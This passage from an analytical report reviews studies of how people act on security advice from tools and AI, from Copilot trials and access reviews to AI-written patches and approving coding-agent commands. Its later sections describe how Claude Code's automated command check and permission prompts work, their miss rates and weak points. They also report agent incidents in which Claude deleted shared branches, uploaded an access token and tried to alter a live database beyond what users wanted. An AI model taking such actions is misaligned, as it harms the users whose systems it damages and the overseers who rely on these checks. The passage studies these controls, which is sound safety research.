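| Add new users to existing policies | One point for the right policy and at least half of the right users, otherwise zero | 0.49 | 0.76 |
| Total, of 4 | | 1.80 | 2.66 |

Baseline policies are a standard minimum set of rules, such as one that blocks outdated sign-in methods. The F1 score combines precision and recall as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), so it is high only if both are high.

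All four improvements were statistically significant, and the total score was 48% higher with the agent. As in the phishing trial, pay ranged from $35 to $85 depending on combined speed and accuracy, and everyone also received $15 for taking part. Participants who trusted the agent therefore had a reason to copy its suggestions without checking them, and a bad policy would not have locked anyone out.

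The aided group took an average of 40 minutes and the unaided group 62, a reduction of about 35%. Bono and colleagues reported a 43% reduction because they adjusted for the difference in accuracy. They fitted a straight line to the unaided group's times and scores, and used it to estimate how long that group would have needed to match the aided group's average score. The 43% implies an estimate of about 71 minutes. The adjustment assumes that unaided participants could have raised their scores by working longer. But the times and scores came from different people, and those who spent longer and scored higher may have been more conscientious.

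### Wrong answers with the agent's help

The aided group still lost a third of the available points. About a quarter of the group failed the task of adding users, even though participants could pass while leaving out up to half of the people who needed protection. The merging task also asked for the content of the combined policy, but the score depended only on which two policies the participant chose, so an answer could earn full marks even if the combined policy would have left a gap or locked people out.

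These scores could be low because participants followed wrong suggestions or because they failed to follow right ones. Bono and colleagues don't report what the agent suggested, whether its suggestions were right, or how many participants adopted them. Some participants who had access to the agent may not have used it. The researchers suggest that administrators spent less time searching and more effort checking, but they present no measurements of checking. They acknowledge that they did not measure "potential overreliance on the agent".

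On the task of adding users, the agent was probably right, since the pass rate rose from 49% to 76%. If so, most of the failures came from people who did not use or did not understand good advice. The low score for finding missing baseline policies may instead reflect advice that was correct but incomplete. Suppose ten policies are missing and the agent correctly names three. An administrator who copies that list has a precision of 100% and a recall of 30%, which gives an F1 score of 0.46, the same as the aided group's average. The seven policies left out would be errors of omission.

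In a blog post about the agent, Microsoft reported that in everyday use it was finding an average of 26 policy gaps per customer per month, and that 73% of customers using it had made meaningful improvements to their security. These figures don't show how often customers followed the agent's suggestions, because a customer that followed one and ignored the other 25 might count among the 73%. The post also doesn't give the share of the 26 gaps that were real.

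Some apparent gaps are deliberate. Microsoft's documentation describes organizations that have many guest users and don't want their standard policies to cover them. Unless an administrator tells the agent to leave guests out, it may suggest unnecessary policies to cover them, because the settings alone don't show that the organization left them out on purpose.

An organization could measure some of this itself. The agent can open a change request for each suggestion in ServiceNow, which many companies use to track such changes, and make the change automatically once someone approves it. The share of requests approved would give an acceptance rate. To measure how often administrators accept wrong advice, someone would also have to determine which suggestions were wrong, preferably without knowing which ones the administrators had approved.

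### The 2024 trial of a chat assistant

Microsoft had run a similar trial a year earlier (Bono and Xu, 2024, *Randomized Controlled Trials for Security Copilot for IT Administrators*). It gave 181 freelancers tasks such as finding out which access policies had caused failed sign-ins and explaining how a policy would affect users. About half could use Security Copilot, a chat assistant that can look up an organization's settings and logs. The participants were less experienced than those in the 2025 trial, and 61 had a year or less of experience in identity management.

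| Type of question | Unaided score | Aided score |
|---|---|---|
| Select all answers that apply | 68% | 82% |
| Multiple choice | 45% | 50% |
| Written answer | 22% | 55% |
| All questions | 47% | 63% |

The assistant helped most with written answers, but the scoring favored long ones. A language model counted how many key facts from a list each answer contained, and Bono and Xu don't mention deducting points for false statements. A participant could score well by pasting in a long response from the assistant, even if it contained mistakes.

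The multiple-choice questions were a better test of judgment, because they asked how particular policy settings would affect users and security. Aided participants got half of them wrong, and their advantage over the unaided group was not statistically significant. They also took about 25% longer than the unaided group after adjustment for accuracy, partly because the assistant was slow to respond.

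Participants' confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy. On average, the aided group rated their own effectiveness at 88.3 out of 100 and the unaided group at 87.9, although their scores were 63% and 47%. Every aided participant agreed that the assistant had improved the quality of their work. Most also overestimated how much time it had saved. The average saving was about 18 minutes, but 65% thought they had saved more than 20 minutes and 42% more than 30. Administrators who feel this effective may see little reason to check the assistant's answers, and a company that surveys them about a tool will learn little about its errors.

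Like the 2025 trial, this one had no planted errors and did not record which of the assistant's statements participants accepted.

### What managers do in access reviews

Many organizations must regularly check whether employees still need their permissions, often because of financial or health regulations. In these access reviews, a manager or the person responsible for an application decides whether to keep or remove each permission on a list. These decisions are simpler than designing a policy, and researchers have counted them.

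Groll (2025), in *Sustainable Compliance in Identity and Access Management*, includes data from a quarterly review at a European company with more than 15,000 employees. The analysis first appeared in Groll, Kern and colleagues (2021), *Monitoring Access Reviews by Crowd Labelling*. The company asked 855 reviewers to make 71,464 decisions about the permissions of 10,891 employees:

| Decision | Number | Share |
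|---|---|---|
| Keep | 67,116 | 93.9% |
| Remove | 887 | 1.2% |
| No decision | 3,461 | 4.8% |

Reviewers therefore kept 98.7% of the permissions on which they made a decision. Nobody knew how many permissions employees no longer needed, so it was unclear whether reviewers had kept too many. In *Digital Nudges for Access Reviews*, Baumer, Reittinger and colleagues (2024) asked ten experts to estimate the share of unneeded permissions in medium-sized and large organizations. The average estimate was 22.8%, which Baumer and colleagues contrast with the 1.2% that reviewers removed.

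If 22.8% of the decided permissions were unneeded, reviewers kept at least 94% of those roughly 15,500 permissions, even if every removal was correct. But the experts were not estimating this company's share, and a company that reviews permissions every quarter may already have removed many unneeded ones. If only 2% were unneeded, reviewers could have kept as few as 35% of them. Groll and his co-authors said they had expected mostly "keep" decisions because most permissions are correct.

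They also looked for individual mistakes by training a model for each reviewer to predict that person's decisions. The other reviewers' models then voted on each decision, and models trained on more decisions about similar employees and permissions counted for more. The method flagged a "keep" decision if too few of the votes supported it. In one large application, where reviewers had kept 34,744 permissions, it flagged 33 decisions, and experts at the two companies involved in the research confirmed that 30 were wrong.

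The 30 errors are a minimum, because Groll and his co-authors set the method to flag only a few strong candidates. Some errors arose because the reviewer lacked information. In one case, a manager knew that two employees had left the company and marked their permissions for removal, but a system administrator who had not heard kept the ones on his own list. Other reviewers had apparently pressed the wrong button or decided too quickly.

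Reviewers also have reasons to keep a permission when in doubt. An employee who loses a permission they need will complain, and the reviewer will get the blame. An unneeded permission may go unnoticed, and as Baumer and colleagues point out, everyone who approved it in earlier reviews shares the responsibility.

Presenting information better seems to save reviewers time but do little for their accuracy. In *To Authorize or Not Authorize*, Jaferian, Rashtian and Beznosov (2014) designed a new review screen and compared it with two commercial systems in a study of 340 people. The new screen made reviews more efficient in five of seven tasks, but it improved accuracy in only one and reduced it in another.

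### An experiment with preselected answers

Baumer and colleagues tested a simple kind of recommendation, a preselected answer. They asked 102 university students in Germany to act as the head of a fictional marketing department and review 160 permissions. Half were unneeded, and a short document about each team's work contained enough information to judge them all. The researchers randomly assigned 34 students to each of three versions of the screen. One preselected "keep" for every permission, another preselected "remove", and the third preselected nothing.

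The preselected answer was therefore right for half the permissions and wrong for the other half. The third group worked unaided and serves as the baseline. The rates below are calculated from the study's published averages.

| Preselected answer | Followed | Same answer with nothing preselected |
|---|---|---|
| Keep a needed permission (right) | 91% | 90% |
| Remove an unneeded permission (right) | 80% | 75% |
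| Keep an unneeded permission (wrong) | 26% | 25% |
| Remove a needed permission (wrong) | 16% | 10% |

Students accepted wrong advice about 21% of the time across both kinds of error, but students made the same mistakes 17.5% of the time when nothing was preselected, so the preselected answers added fewer than four percentage points. The three groups differed significantly in the number of removals but not in the measures of accuracy.

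A few careless people account for much of the effect. One student in the "keep" group kept all 160 permissions, and one in the "remove" group removed all 160. Without the first student, those who saw "keep" would have kept about 24% of the unneeded permissions, slightly below the baseline. Without the second, students would have wrongly removed about 14% of the needed permissions instead of 16%.

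Baumer and colleagues write that the "remove" group revoked fewer unneeded permissions than the group with nothing preselected. Their averages imply that it revoked more, about 64 of the 80 compared with about 60. They base the comparison on the share of each student's kept permissions that were unneeded, and a few extreme results can distort the average of those shares. The "remove" group also revoked more needed permissions, about 13 compared with 8, so it made more errors overall.

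Preselected answers also saved time. Students took an average of 26 minutes with nothing selected, 19 with "keep" selected and 21 with "remove" selected. Even the slowest group spent only about ten seconds per permission. Time spent was generally a poor predictor of accuracy, but the six students who finished in six minutes or less did much worse than the rest.

The experts whom Baumer and colleagues interviewed had expected worse results than the experiment found, because they feared that reviewers would adopt preselected answers without thinking, especially if they trusted the software. The experiment was a weak test of that fear. The same answer was preselected on every row, so it gave students no information about any particular permission. In Microsoft's phishing trial, where each email had its own verdict and explanation, a wrong "harmless" verdict raised the share of missed attacks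 by 29 percentage points. An AI tool that recommended keeping or removing each permission, with a reason, would be more like the phishing agent, so its wrong recommendations might have a much larger effect than the preselected answers had on these students.

Working managers also have less information than the students, who had a complete guide and did not risk upsetting colleagues. Requiring managers to justify each decision may not make them more careful. An identity manager at an insurance company told the researchers that the company had once made reviewers enter a note for each permission, and one reviewer typed question marks in every box. Baumer and one of the three co-authors work for Nexis, which sells the review software used in the experiment, though the results do not favor preselected answers.

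## Automated findings on cloud settings and vulnerable packages

Many security recommendations, unlike the permissions in an access review, sit in a queue until someone gets to them. A scanner reports a storage bucket (an online folder) that anyone can read, a permission that nobody uses, or a package (ready-made code from another developer) with a known flaw, but someone still has to change the system to fix the problem.

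After operators agree with a finding, someone still has to find out who owns the system, judge what the change might break, and often wait for an agreed time to make it. Uptake, the share of recommendations that lead to a fix, therefore depends on effort as well as on whether people believe the advice. In one study, open-source developers merged about three-quarters of the security updates that a tool had prepared for them. By November 2026, open-source developers had fixed only about one in eight of the flaws that an AI company had reported to them. Neither rate measures how much developers trusted the source.

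### Closed findings and fixed findings

Tamnoon (2026), which sells help with fixing cloud findings, analyzed 14.86 million findings from hundreds of organizations. At the end of May 2026, 53% were still open. Critical findings that had closed took an average of 150 days. In the previous edition (Perez, St.Onge and Barringhaus, 2025), which covered 4.76 million findings from Amazon's cloud alone, the average was 128 days.

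Tamnoon describes the 53% inconsistently, in one place as the open share of all findings and in another as the open share for the current year alone. If the figure covers only 2026, the oldest finding was five months old, and many would still be open even at organizations that eventually fix everything. The 150-day average covers only closed findings, so clearing a three-year-old backlog raises the average, and findings that are never fixed don't affect it.

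"Closed" also covers several outcomes. Tamnoon takes each finding's status from the platform that raised it and does not separate real fixes from deleted resources, formal exceptions and changed rules. One industry analyst told Perez and colleagues that he had only ever seen alert counts fall when a team created generous ignore rules. The status therefore says little about what anyone thought of the advice:

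| What happened | Status |
|---|---|
| An engineer agreed and changed the setting | Closed |
| A team deleted the server for unrelated reasons | Closed |
| A manager accepted the risk | Closed |
| Someone switched off the rule | Closed |
| An engineer agreed but is waiting for a safe time to make the change | Open |
| An engineer judged it a false alarm and moved on | Open |
| A second tool reported a problem that the team already had on its list | Open |
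| Nobody read it | Open |

Among the 35 most common kinds of finding, critical ones took about 151 days longer to close than those one grade lower, according to Perez and colleagues. Distrust clearly doesn't explain all of this delay, because if engineers simply ignored advice they did not believe, the most serious warnings should have closed first. Perez and colleagues blame the difficulty of finding an owner and planning a safe change. Tamnoon adds that failed patches have left many teams afraid to touch live systems that nobody fully understands. Both explanations fit the pattern better than disbelief does, although they also suit a company that sells this kind of help.

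### How many findings deserve a fix?

The severity label on a finding is a recommendation about what to fix first, and platforms differ in the labels they assign. Perez and colleagues describe one network setting, unrestricted access to high-risk ports, that two platforms graded "informational" and three graded "critical".

A scanner's rules don't take account of where a fault occurs. In *Contextualization of Third-Party Cloud Security Findings* (2026), Goldberg and Engelberg of the security company Sola examined 599 rules that had produced about 99,000 findings. Each rule gave the same severity whatever system it fired on. They then had an AI agent investigate 9,967 findings that two commercial platforms had graded "high". For each one, the agent looked at the flagged resource, the systems connected to it and data from other security products. It lowered the grade of 58.5% of the findings,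 raised 16.6% and left 24.9% unchanged.

Most of the reductions had simple causes, such as a flagged resource that wasn't connected to anything or that no internet traffic could reach. Of 138 rules that the researchers examined in detail, 62 produced some findings that the agent lowered and others that it raised, nearly always within a single organization's environment. A rule about open network ports, for instance, overstated the danger when only internal systems were behind the port and understated it when the internet could reach them. An engineer who saw several harmless findings from that rule could reasonably start to ignore it and then miss a dangerous one.

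Goldberg and Engelberg checked the facts that decided the agent's new severity grades, such as whether a server was running, against the live systems. They confirmed 99.4% of the facts they could test, or 81.8% if every unchecked fact counts as wrong. This does not establish that the grades themselves were right. They had no record of attacks to show whether the downgraded findings were safer, and they did not measure how often the agent overlooked an important fact.

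The agent's instructions also favored downgrades. One observed protection was enough to lower a grade, but raising it required evidence of greater danger and a check that no protection blocked it. Tsegai and colleagues gave their triage system the opposite preference. The share of findings that look overstated therefore depends partly on whether the designers worried more about overstating or understating the danger. Wiz's *The State of Cloud Risk 2026* (2026) also describes most high-severity findings as lacking a path to compromise, but Wiz sells a product that identifies those that do have one.

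An alert about a public storage bucket can be reasonable both to raise and to dismiss. Goldberg and Engelberg cite research on more than 1,000 buckets in which over 80% of default public-access alerts were false alarms. A company may want the public to read its logos, software downloads or legal notices, as Perez and colleagues point out, and a scanner can't recognize these cases unless someone specifies them. But Perez and colleagues also report that public buckets, about 1.5% of all buckets on Amazon's storage service, are among the cloud assets most often involved in data breaches.

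To prove that someone ignored a warning before a breach through a public bucket, investigators would have to establish that a scanner had reported the bucket beforehand, that the report had reached someone able to change the setting, and what that person decided. Investigators could trace the alarm at Target from Bangalore to Minneapolis, but neither of Tamnoon's datasets links findings to later breaches. Even a finding that describes the route an attacker took is weak evidence that staff could have picked it out in advance, because an organization with thousands of open findings may well have one that matches.

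### An unused permission that a yearly job needs

Unused permissions are hard to judge even when the scanner has its facts right. Suppose a company has an automated job that copies its closed accounts to an archive every January 5, using a service account with permission to write there. On September 1, a scanner that checks the past 90 days of activity reports that the service account hasn't used this permission and recommends removing it. If the company does, the job will fail in January.

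The report is accurate, so an engineer accepts it. Nothing breaks for four months. On January 5 the job fails because it can't write to the archive. If the job reports the failure, someone has to connect it to a change made in September. If it doesn't, the company may learn of the missing records only when its auditors ask for them.

With a 90-day window, the permission looks unused for about 275 days of the year, so the tool would probably recommend removing it on any given run. A 13-month window would include the last use, but permissions that people no longer needed would also stay in place for at least 13 months. A trial period might not help either. If the company had spent October logging what the change would block, as Microsoft's report-only mode does for access policies, it would have found nothing.

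The example also shows that wrong-advice acceptance can be hard to define. The permission was unused but would be needed later, so the engineer followed wrong advice only if "right" means that nobody would need the permission. A company that scored its recommendations in December would record a success. An engineer who knew about the job might leave the recommendation open, and a report on uptake would then count that good decision as neglect.

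A measure of how often engineers follow recommendations about permissions would need to separate these cases. Tamnoon reports that findings about identities and permissions closed faster in 2026 than in 2025, but it does not say how many permissions engineers removed or how many removals they had to reverse.

### What maintainers do with security reports

Many organizations describe their servers and networks in scripts, known as infrastructure code, so one mistake in a script can affect every system it creates. Tools can search these scripts for patterns that suggest a weakness. *GLITCH* (2022) lists nine such patterns, including a password written directly into the script and the use of the address 0.0.0.0, which can allow connections from every network.

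Rahman and colleagues tested whether the people responsible for such scripts agreed with these findings. In *Security Smells in Ansible and Chef Scripts* (2019), they ran a detection tool on 50,323 scripts from 813 open-source projects, selected 1,000 findings at random and sent a bug report about each. They received 94 responses, 65 of which agreed with the reported finding.

Maintainers therefore agreed with 69% of the reports they answered, but that was only 6.5% of all the reports. The true share could be anywhere from 6.5% to 97%, because the maintainers who didn't reply may have thought differently from those who did. These figures count only agreement that a pattern is a weakness, which is easier than fixing it.

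Far more data now exist on flaws that AI models find. Anthropic (2026) publishes a running count of the vulnerabilities that its Claude models have found in open-source software and that it has reported to maintainers. Openwall (2026) recorded the figures from May, when Anthropic first published them:

| | May 22, 2026 | November 2, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws reported | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Flaws with a known patch | 97 | 629 |
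| Share with a known patch | 6% | 12% |

The share of reported flaws with a patch depends heavily on when one looks, because new reports keep arriving. A fairer test would follow one batch of reports over time. The published totals imply that at most 39% of the flaws Anthropic had reported by May 22 had a patch by November, more than five months later. That figure assumes all 629 patches were for flaws in that batch. Anthropic says the software industry usually makes a flaw public 90 days after its discovery, so attackers could have learned of many flaws before a fix existed.

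Maintainers had responded to 3,635 of the 5,087 reports, or 71%, so unread reports explain only part of the delay. False alarms may not explain much of it either, since outside security firms confirmed 94.2% of the 6,376 AI findings they reviewed. However, a maintainer may not intend to fix a confirmed flaw, for example because users can't normally reach the faulty code. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports to maintainers without the outside firms' check, so the 94.2% rate may not apply to those reports.

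Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, doubts the confirmation rate. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells information about vulnerabilities, and examined Anthropic's detailed ledger in September. The ledger listed 202 findings as fixed and 245 as withdrawn, but these counts don't give an error rate because another 2,096 findings were still awaiting a known fix. The number of fixes is also uncertain, since Anthropic's dashboard showed 421 at the time.

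Garrity provides more direct evidence on severity. Among findings graded by both Claude and maintainers, Claude rated 91.5% critical or high, while maintainers rated only 51.3% that severe. So a maintainer who postpones a report marked "critical" may have read it carefully and concluded that it was less urgent. Maintainers had also patched 18 of the published flaws before Anthropic reported them, so the reports could not have led to those fixes.

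### Updates that take one click

People follow recommendations much more often when a tool prepares the change itself. GitHub's Dependabot watches for packages with known flaws and proposes an update that a developer can merge into the project. *Automating Dependency Updates in Practice* (2022) found that developers merged 74.53% of its security updates. An earlier study of a preview version found 65.42%. The 2022 study suggests that developers may have become more receptive to the updates, or that it happened to select more receptive projects.

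Developers merged more than 70% of Dependabot's updates, whether or not these concerned security, so the merge rate does not measure how many developers believed the security warning. They may merge an update because their tests pass and newer versions are generally better, without considering whether the flaw it fixes affects them.

A project that uses a vulnerable package is often not exposed to the flaw. Goldberg and Engelberg cite a study of 60 projects in which up to 73.3% of those with outdated packages were not exposed. In another study, checking whether a program could reach the vulnerable code removed 81% of the false alarms from a widely used package scanner. A developer may reasonably accept a probably unnecessary update that takes a minute to merge but refuse one that requires a week of rewriting.

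Developers also took longer to merge security updates than ordinary ones, which took a median of about four hours, perhaps because they examined security updates more carefully or because these updates more often went to neglected projects. Developers did not merge a quarter of the security updates, but some of these may have failed the project's tests, and others may have become obsolete when a newer version appeared. Counting such updates as rejected advice would overstate developers' skepticism.

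### When AI writes the fix

A package update installs code that the package's developers have released. When an AI model writes a new fix instead, the operator has to judge the code as well as the finding. 1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026) measured how often such fixes work.

The researchers chose six recently disclosed flaws in software such as Linux and Google Chrome, each of which required changes in several places. They asked two models, OpenAI's ChatGPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, to write 540 patches for each flaw. The instructions varied, and some contained wrong information about the cause of the flaw or how to fix it. After excluding 400 attempts in which a model appeared to have looked for the official fix, they analyzed 6,080 patches:

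| Result | Share of patches |
|---|---|
| Fixed the flaw without causing other problems | 26.0% |
| Fixed the flaw but wrongly changed how the software behaves | 20.1% |
| Left the flaw open, added a new one, or both | 53.9% |

The researchers had expected a success rate above 67%. News reports give different figures, apparently because they define success differently. CyberScoop's *More than half of AI-generated patches are broken* reports a 47% success rate, close to the 46.1% of patches that fixed the flaw with or without unwanted changes. The difference would matter to an operator because a patch that blocks legitimate requests can cause an outage.

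*1Password Finds AI Security Patches Fail More Than Half the Time* (Underhill, 2026) reports that the models succeeded 65.0% of the time with accurate guidance, 50.4% with none and 15.2% with wrong guidance. They often followed wrong instructions even when their own test results contradicted them. 1Password counts only fixes without side effects and gives 31% for accurate guidance and 15% for wrong guidance. The two accounts nearly agree on wrong guidance but differ widely on accurate guidance, so one of them may have mixed the two measures, though both show a large drop when the guidance is wrong. An organization that uses one tool to diagnose a flaw and another to write the fix should therefore expect errors in the diagnosis to carry over into the code.

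More than a third of the patches that worked would be hard to review because they blocked the known route of attack without removing the underlying weakness. For a flaw in Spring AI, a toolkit for building AI applications, both models often filtered out certain characters to make the demonstration attack fail, when the right fix was to replace the unsafe component that processed them. A reviewer who repeated the demonstration would see it fail and might well approve the patch, though a differently worded attack could still succeed.

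The 26% is not a general error rate for AI-written fixes, because the researchers deliberately chose complicated flaws and results varied widely among the six. 1Password reports feedback that its cost limits and default settings may have limited the models' performance. CyberScoop notes that the study did not include newer models, such as Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which those companies describe as much better at security work.

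Fixes for ordinary software problems can introduce flaws too. *Are AI-Generated Fixes Secure?* (Sajadi, Damevski and Chatterjee, 2025) compared patches for more than 20,000 reported issues and found that Llama 3.3, an older model from Meta, introduced nearly nine times as many new vulnerabilities as human developers did. The model did not have the tools that current coding agents use to run and test their changes.

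Neither study measured how many of the bad patches an engineer would have accepted. That number will depend on how engineers review them. Tim Jarrett of Veracode, which sells code-security testing, told CyberScoop that teams should review and accept an AI-written patch like any other change. He also expected that, as the volume of code grows, 90% of human reviews might amount to confirming that an automated cross-check had passed. A reviewer who works that way will catch few errors that the cross-check misses.

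## Approving an AI coding agent's commands

An engineer can inspect an AI-written patch before merging it, but the commands an AI coding agent runs while it works take effect immediately, so the engineer has to judge them before they run. Coding agents have usually used permission prompts for this.

Anthropic has published figures on how often people approve these prompts in its coding agent, Claude Code. It also studied 1,053 paid testers, 86% of whom approved a planted dangerous command that they should have rejected.

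### What a permission prompt asks

A developer gives Claude Code a task, such as fixing a bug, in ordinary language, and the agent reads files, edits code and runs commands until it has finished. In manual mode, it needs approval before most actions that edit files, run shell commands or use the network, according to Anthropic's documentation, *Permission modes*.

A coding agent's shell commands usually run with the developer's access. If the developer can administer a company's cloud account, one command can delete a customer database, shut down the company's servers or give a stranger permission to read its files. An outage at Amazon, described in the next section, involved a coding agent with access to live systems.

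Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes incidents from the company's own records. Claude misread an instruction and deleted branches (separate versions of the code) from a shared server. It also uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster and tried to change the structure of a live database. Anthropic attributes these incidents to overeagerness, meaning that the agent tried to help but went further than the user wanted. The same commands would have been correct if the user had asked for them, so a person deciding whether to approve a command needs to know what it does and whether it is part of the task.

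The text of a command may not show what the command will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) finds that weak user review contributed to 105 of 290 reports about agents and users' files. In 80 of the 105, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt gave too little information to judge; some reports fall in both groups. For example, a prompt to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it runs whatever code the file contains.

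For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115 about such requests. Practitioners said they considered an action's risk and scope, whether it suited the task, and where the agent was running. They were less sure what agents did behind the scenes, including how the agents used data.

### How often users approve

Anthropic first reported that users approved 93% of permission prompts. Its later *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) puts the figure at 97%. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many people approve by reflex, though careful users would also approve nearly everything if nearly every command were safe.

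The rise from 93% to 97% is just as hard to interpret. Users may have become less careful, or newer models may propose fewer bad commands. The mix of people who see prompts may also have changed, because Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced an automated alternative to them in March.

Users are much more willing to reject a plan than a command. Claude Code can describe what it intends to do before it changes anything, and users reject 39% of these plans. This suggests they don't simply agree with whatever the agent proposes. However, a user who rejects a plan can tell Claude what to change and get a new one, so many rejections may be requests for revision. A plan is also easier to assess than a command because it sets out the whole approach. Anthropic doesn't report whether rejected plans are worse than approved ones.

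The 97% figure excludes commands that never produced a prompt. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule approving some shell commands in advance. Many of these rules covered any program in Python or JavaScript, which in practice allows almost any command. At some point, 62% of users had switched prompts off or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and 25% of interactive sessions started with prompts off. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approval may reflect fatigue, so software shouldn't treat it as a lasting preference.

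Experienced users rely on prompts less. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), people who had used Claude Code fewer than 50 times let it work without any approvals in about 20% of sessions. By their 750th session, the share was over 40%. Over a similar range of experience, the share of turns in which users interrupted Claude rose from 5% to 9%. (A turn is the work Claude does before it stops or the user steps in.)

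Anthropic suggests that experienced users have moved from approving each step to watching and intervening. This may be a sensible way to supervise code edits, which are easy to undo, but it gives less protection against a command that deletes data in a second. Users most often interrupted Claude to give it missing technical information or corrections (32%), and next most often because it was slow, stuck or excessive (17%).

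### One dangerous command per session

To measure how often people accept a dangerous command, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. The testers worked on code in an environment built for the study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not for which behavior. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no harm because only the displayed text had changed.

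Anthropic also gave the same commands to its automated check, an AI model that reviews commands in place of the user. The testers rejected 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), and the check blocked 937 (89.0%). Anthropic reports that the check blocked 800 commands that testers approved, while testers rejected six that the check allowed. The remaining numbers follow by subtraction:

| | Check blocked | Check allowed | Total |
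|---|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Testers in the coding study accepted the wrong advice 86.4% of the time (95% confidence interval about 84% to 88%). Analysts in Microsoft's phishing trial accepted only about half of the wrong verdicts. The coding study had no unaided group, but few testers would have typed a clearly dangerous command unprompted, so the agent's proposals probably account for nearly all of the 910 approvals. In contrast, the phishing analysts would have made many of their errors without any advice.

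Running a command only if both the tester and the check allowed it would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%. That detection rate is about 0.6 percentage points higher than with the check alone (89.0%) and 76 points higher than with the tester alone.

The person added so little partly because testers tended to miss the same commands as the check. If the testers' errors had been unrelated to the check's, they would have rejected about 16 of the 116 commands that the check allowed, but they rejected only six. Perhaps those commands looked more ordinary than the others.

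The study doesn't report how often testers rejected safe commands. The 97% approval rate in everyday use is a rough substitute, since most of those commands were probably safe. Combining that rate with the testers' 86.4% gives a discrimination (*d′*) of about 0.8 and a response bias (*c*) of about −1.5. For harmless verdicts in the phishing trial, the figures were about 1.2 and −0.5. The 97% and 86.4% come from different people, so the calculation is only indicative, but it suggests that the testers' errors came more from a very strong tendency to approve than from an inability to tell safe commands from harmful ones.

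### Does fatigue explain the approvals?

Testers rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% of those after 50 or more prompts. The check's performance did not change with session length. One would expect this pattern if people stop reading prompts after approving dozens of safe ones.

However, each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two percentages describe different people. Anthropic doesn't say whether the researchers chose the command's position at random. If they didn't, the testers who got through 50 prompts may have been those who approved everything quickly from the start, in which case fatigue would have less effect than it appears to.

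Testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even early in the session, so fatigue from the session can't explain most of the approvals. They may have picked up the habit of approving requests from other software, failed to understand the commands, or assumed that nothing in a test environment could do much harm.

People can do considerably better in other conditions. For *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) recruited 113 people who did not work in software to supervise a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and shopping. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond its assigned tasks, such as reading the user's bank transactions or buying an airport lounge pass. The 34 participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the overreaching ones.

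Yan's study used only 18 prompts, each describing an action in plain language, including the data, recipient or amount involved. Overreach was also common enough to keep people alert. The two studies also define errors differently. In Yan's study, an action could overreach without doing any harm. For example, 30 of the 34 participants approved a call to the airport to confirm a flight, which many users might welcome. Yan's 40.3% approval rate for overreaching actions therefore isn't directly comparable with the coding testers' 86.4%.

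Another 44 of Yan's participants saw prompts for only ten actions, which a model had picked out as needing a person's decision. The ten included all seven overreaching actions, of which this group blocked 53.9%, slightly less than the group that reviewed everything. At least in a short session, showing people fewer prompts did not make them noticeably better at judging those that remained.

### How often the automated check is wrong

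The tester study also omits how often the check blocked safe commands. This rate matters because a check that blocked every command would catch all the dangerous ones but be useless. Anthropic's earlier account gives this rate for the version it released in March.

The check is part of what Anthropic calls auto mode. It receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't use those explanations to get an action approved. Some actions skip the check, including reading files and editing files within the project. For the rest, a quick first pass blocks anything doubtful, and a slower second pass reasons about whatever the first flagged.

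| | Ordinary actions blocked, of 10,000 | Overreaching actions missed, of 52 |
|---|---|---|
| First pass alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both passes | 0.4% | 17% |

The second pass removes about 95% of the false alarms but also lets through more actions that should have been stopped, which Anthropic accepted to keep the tool usable. Even with both passes, most blocks could be false alarms, because overreaching actions are rare. If one action in 1,000 overreached, the check would stop about eight of the ten overreaching actions in every 10,000, along with about 40 ordinary ones. These false alarms cause little disruption, since Claude receives the refusal and usually finds another way to do the task. A person has to step in only after three refusals in a row or 20 in a session.

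The 17% miss rate comes from only 52 actions, so the true figure could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. All 52 came from real sessions in which an Anthropic employee had rejected the action or someone had flagged it afterwards. The sample therefore excludes overreach that nobody noticed, which the check might miss more often.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. For example, a user might ask Claude to "clean up the PR" (a pull request, a set of code changes waiting for approval), and the check might treat this as permission for a forced update that overwrites the code's shared history. A user who reads the approval prompt has an advantage over the check in these cases because they know what they meant.

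In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested auto mode on deliberately vague infrastructure requests to delete old files, cancel jobs or restart services, and found that the check allowed 70.3% of the unsafe actions it reviewed. They caution that this rate isn't comparable with the 17%, because they designed their test around the hardest cases.

### Harm in live sessions

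Anthropic also compared the two kinds of review in everyday use. It took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to share data. A model rated the severity of any harm in each session, from 0 to 10, and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity score of 7 meant serious damage to a live system, such as deleting rows from a production database.

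Among flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode contained harm of at least that severity that the user hadn't explicitly requested. Manual approval also had the higher rate at every other severity level Anthropic tested.

Users chose their own mode instead of being randomly assigned one, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. Someone working on a live database might choose manual approval because mistakes there are serious, and would be more likely to have a serious accident in either mode. Auto mode users may also have been more experienced.

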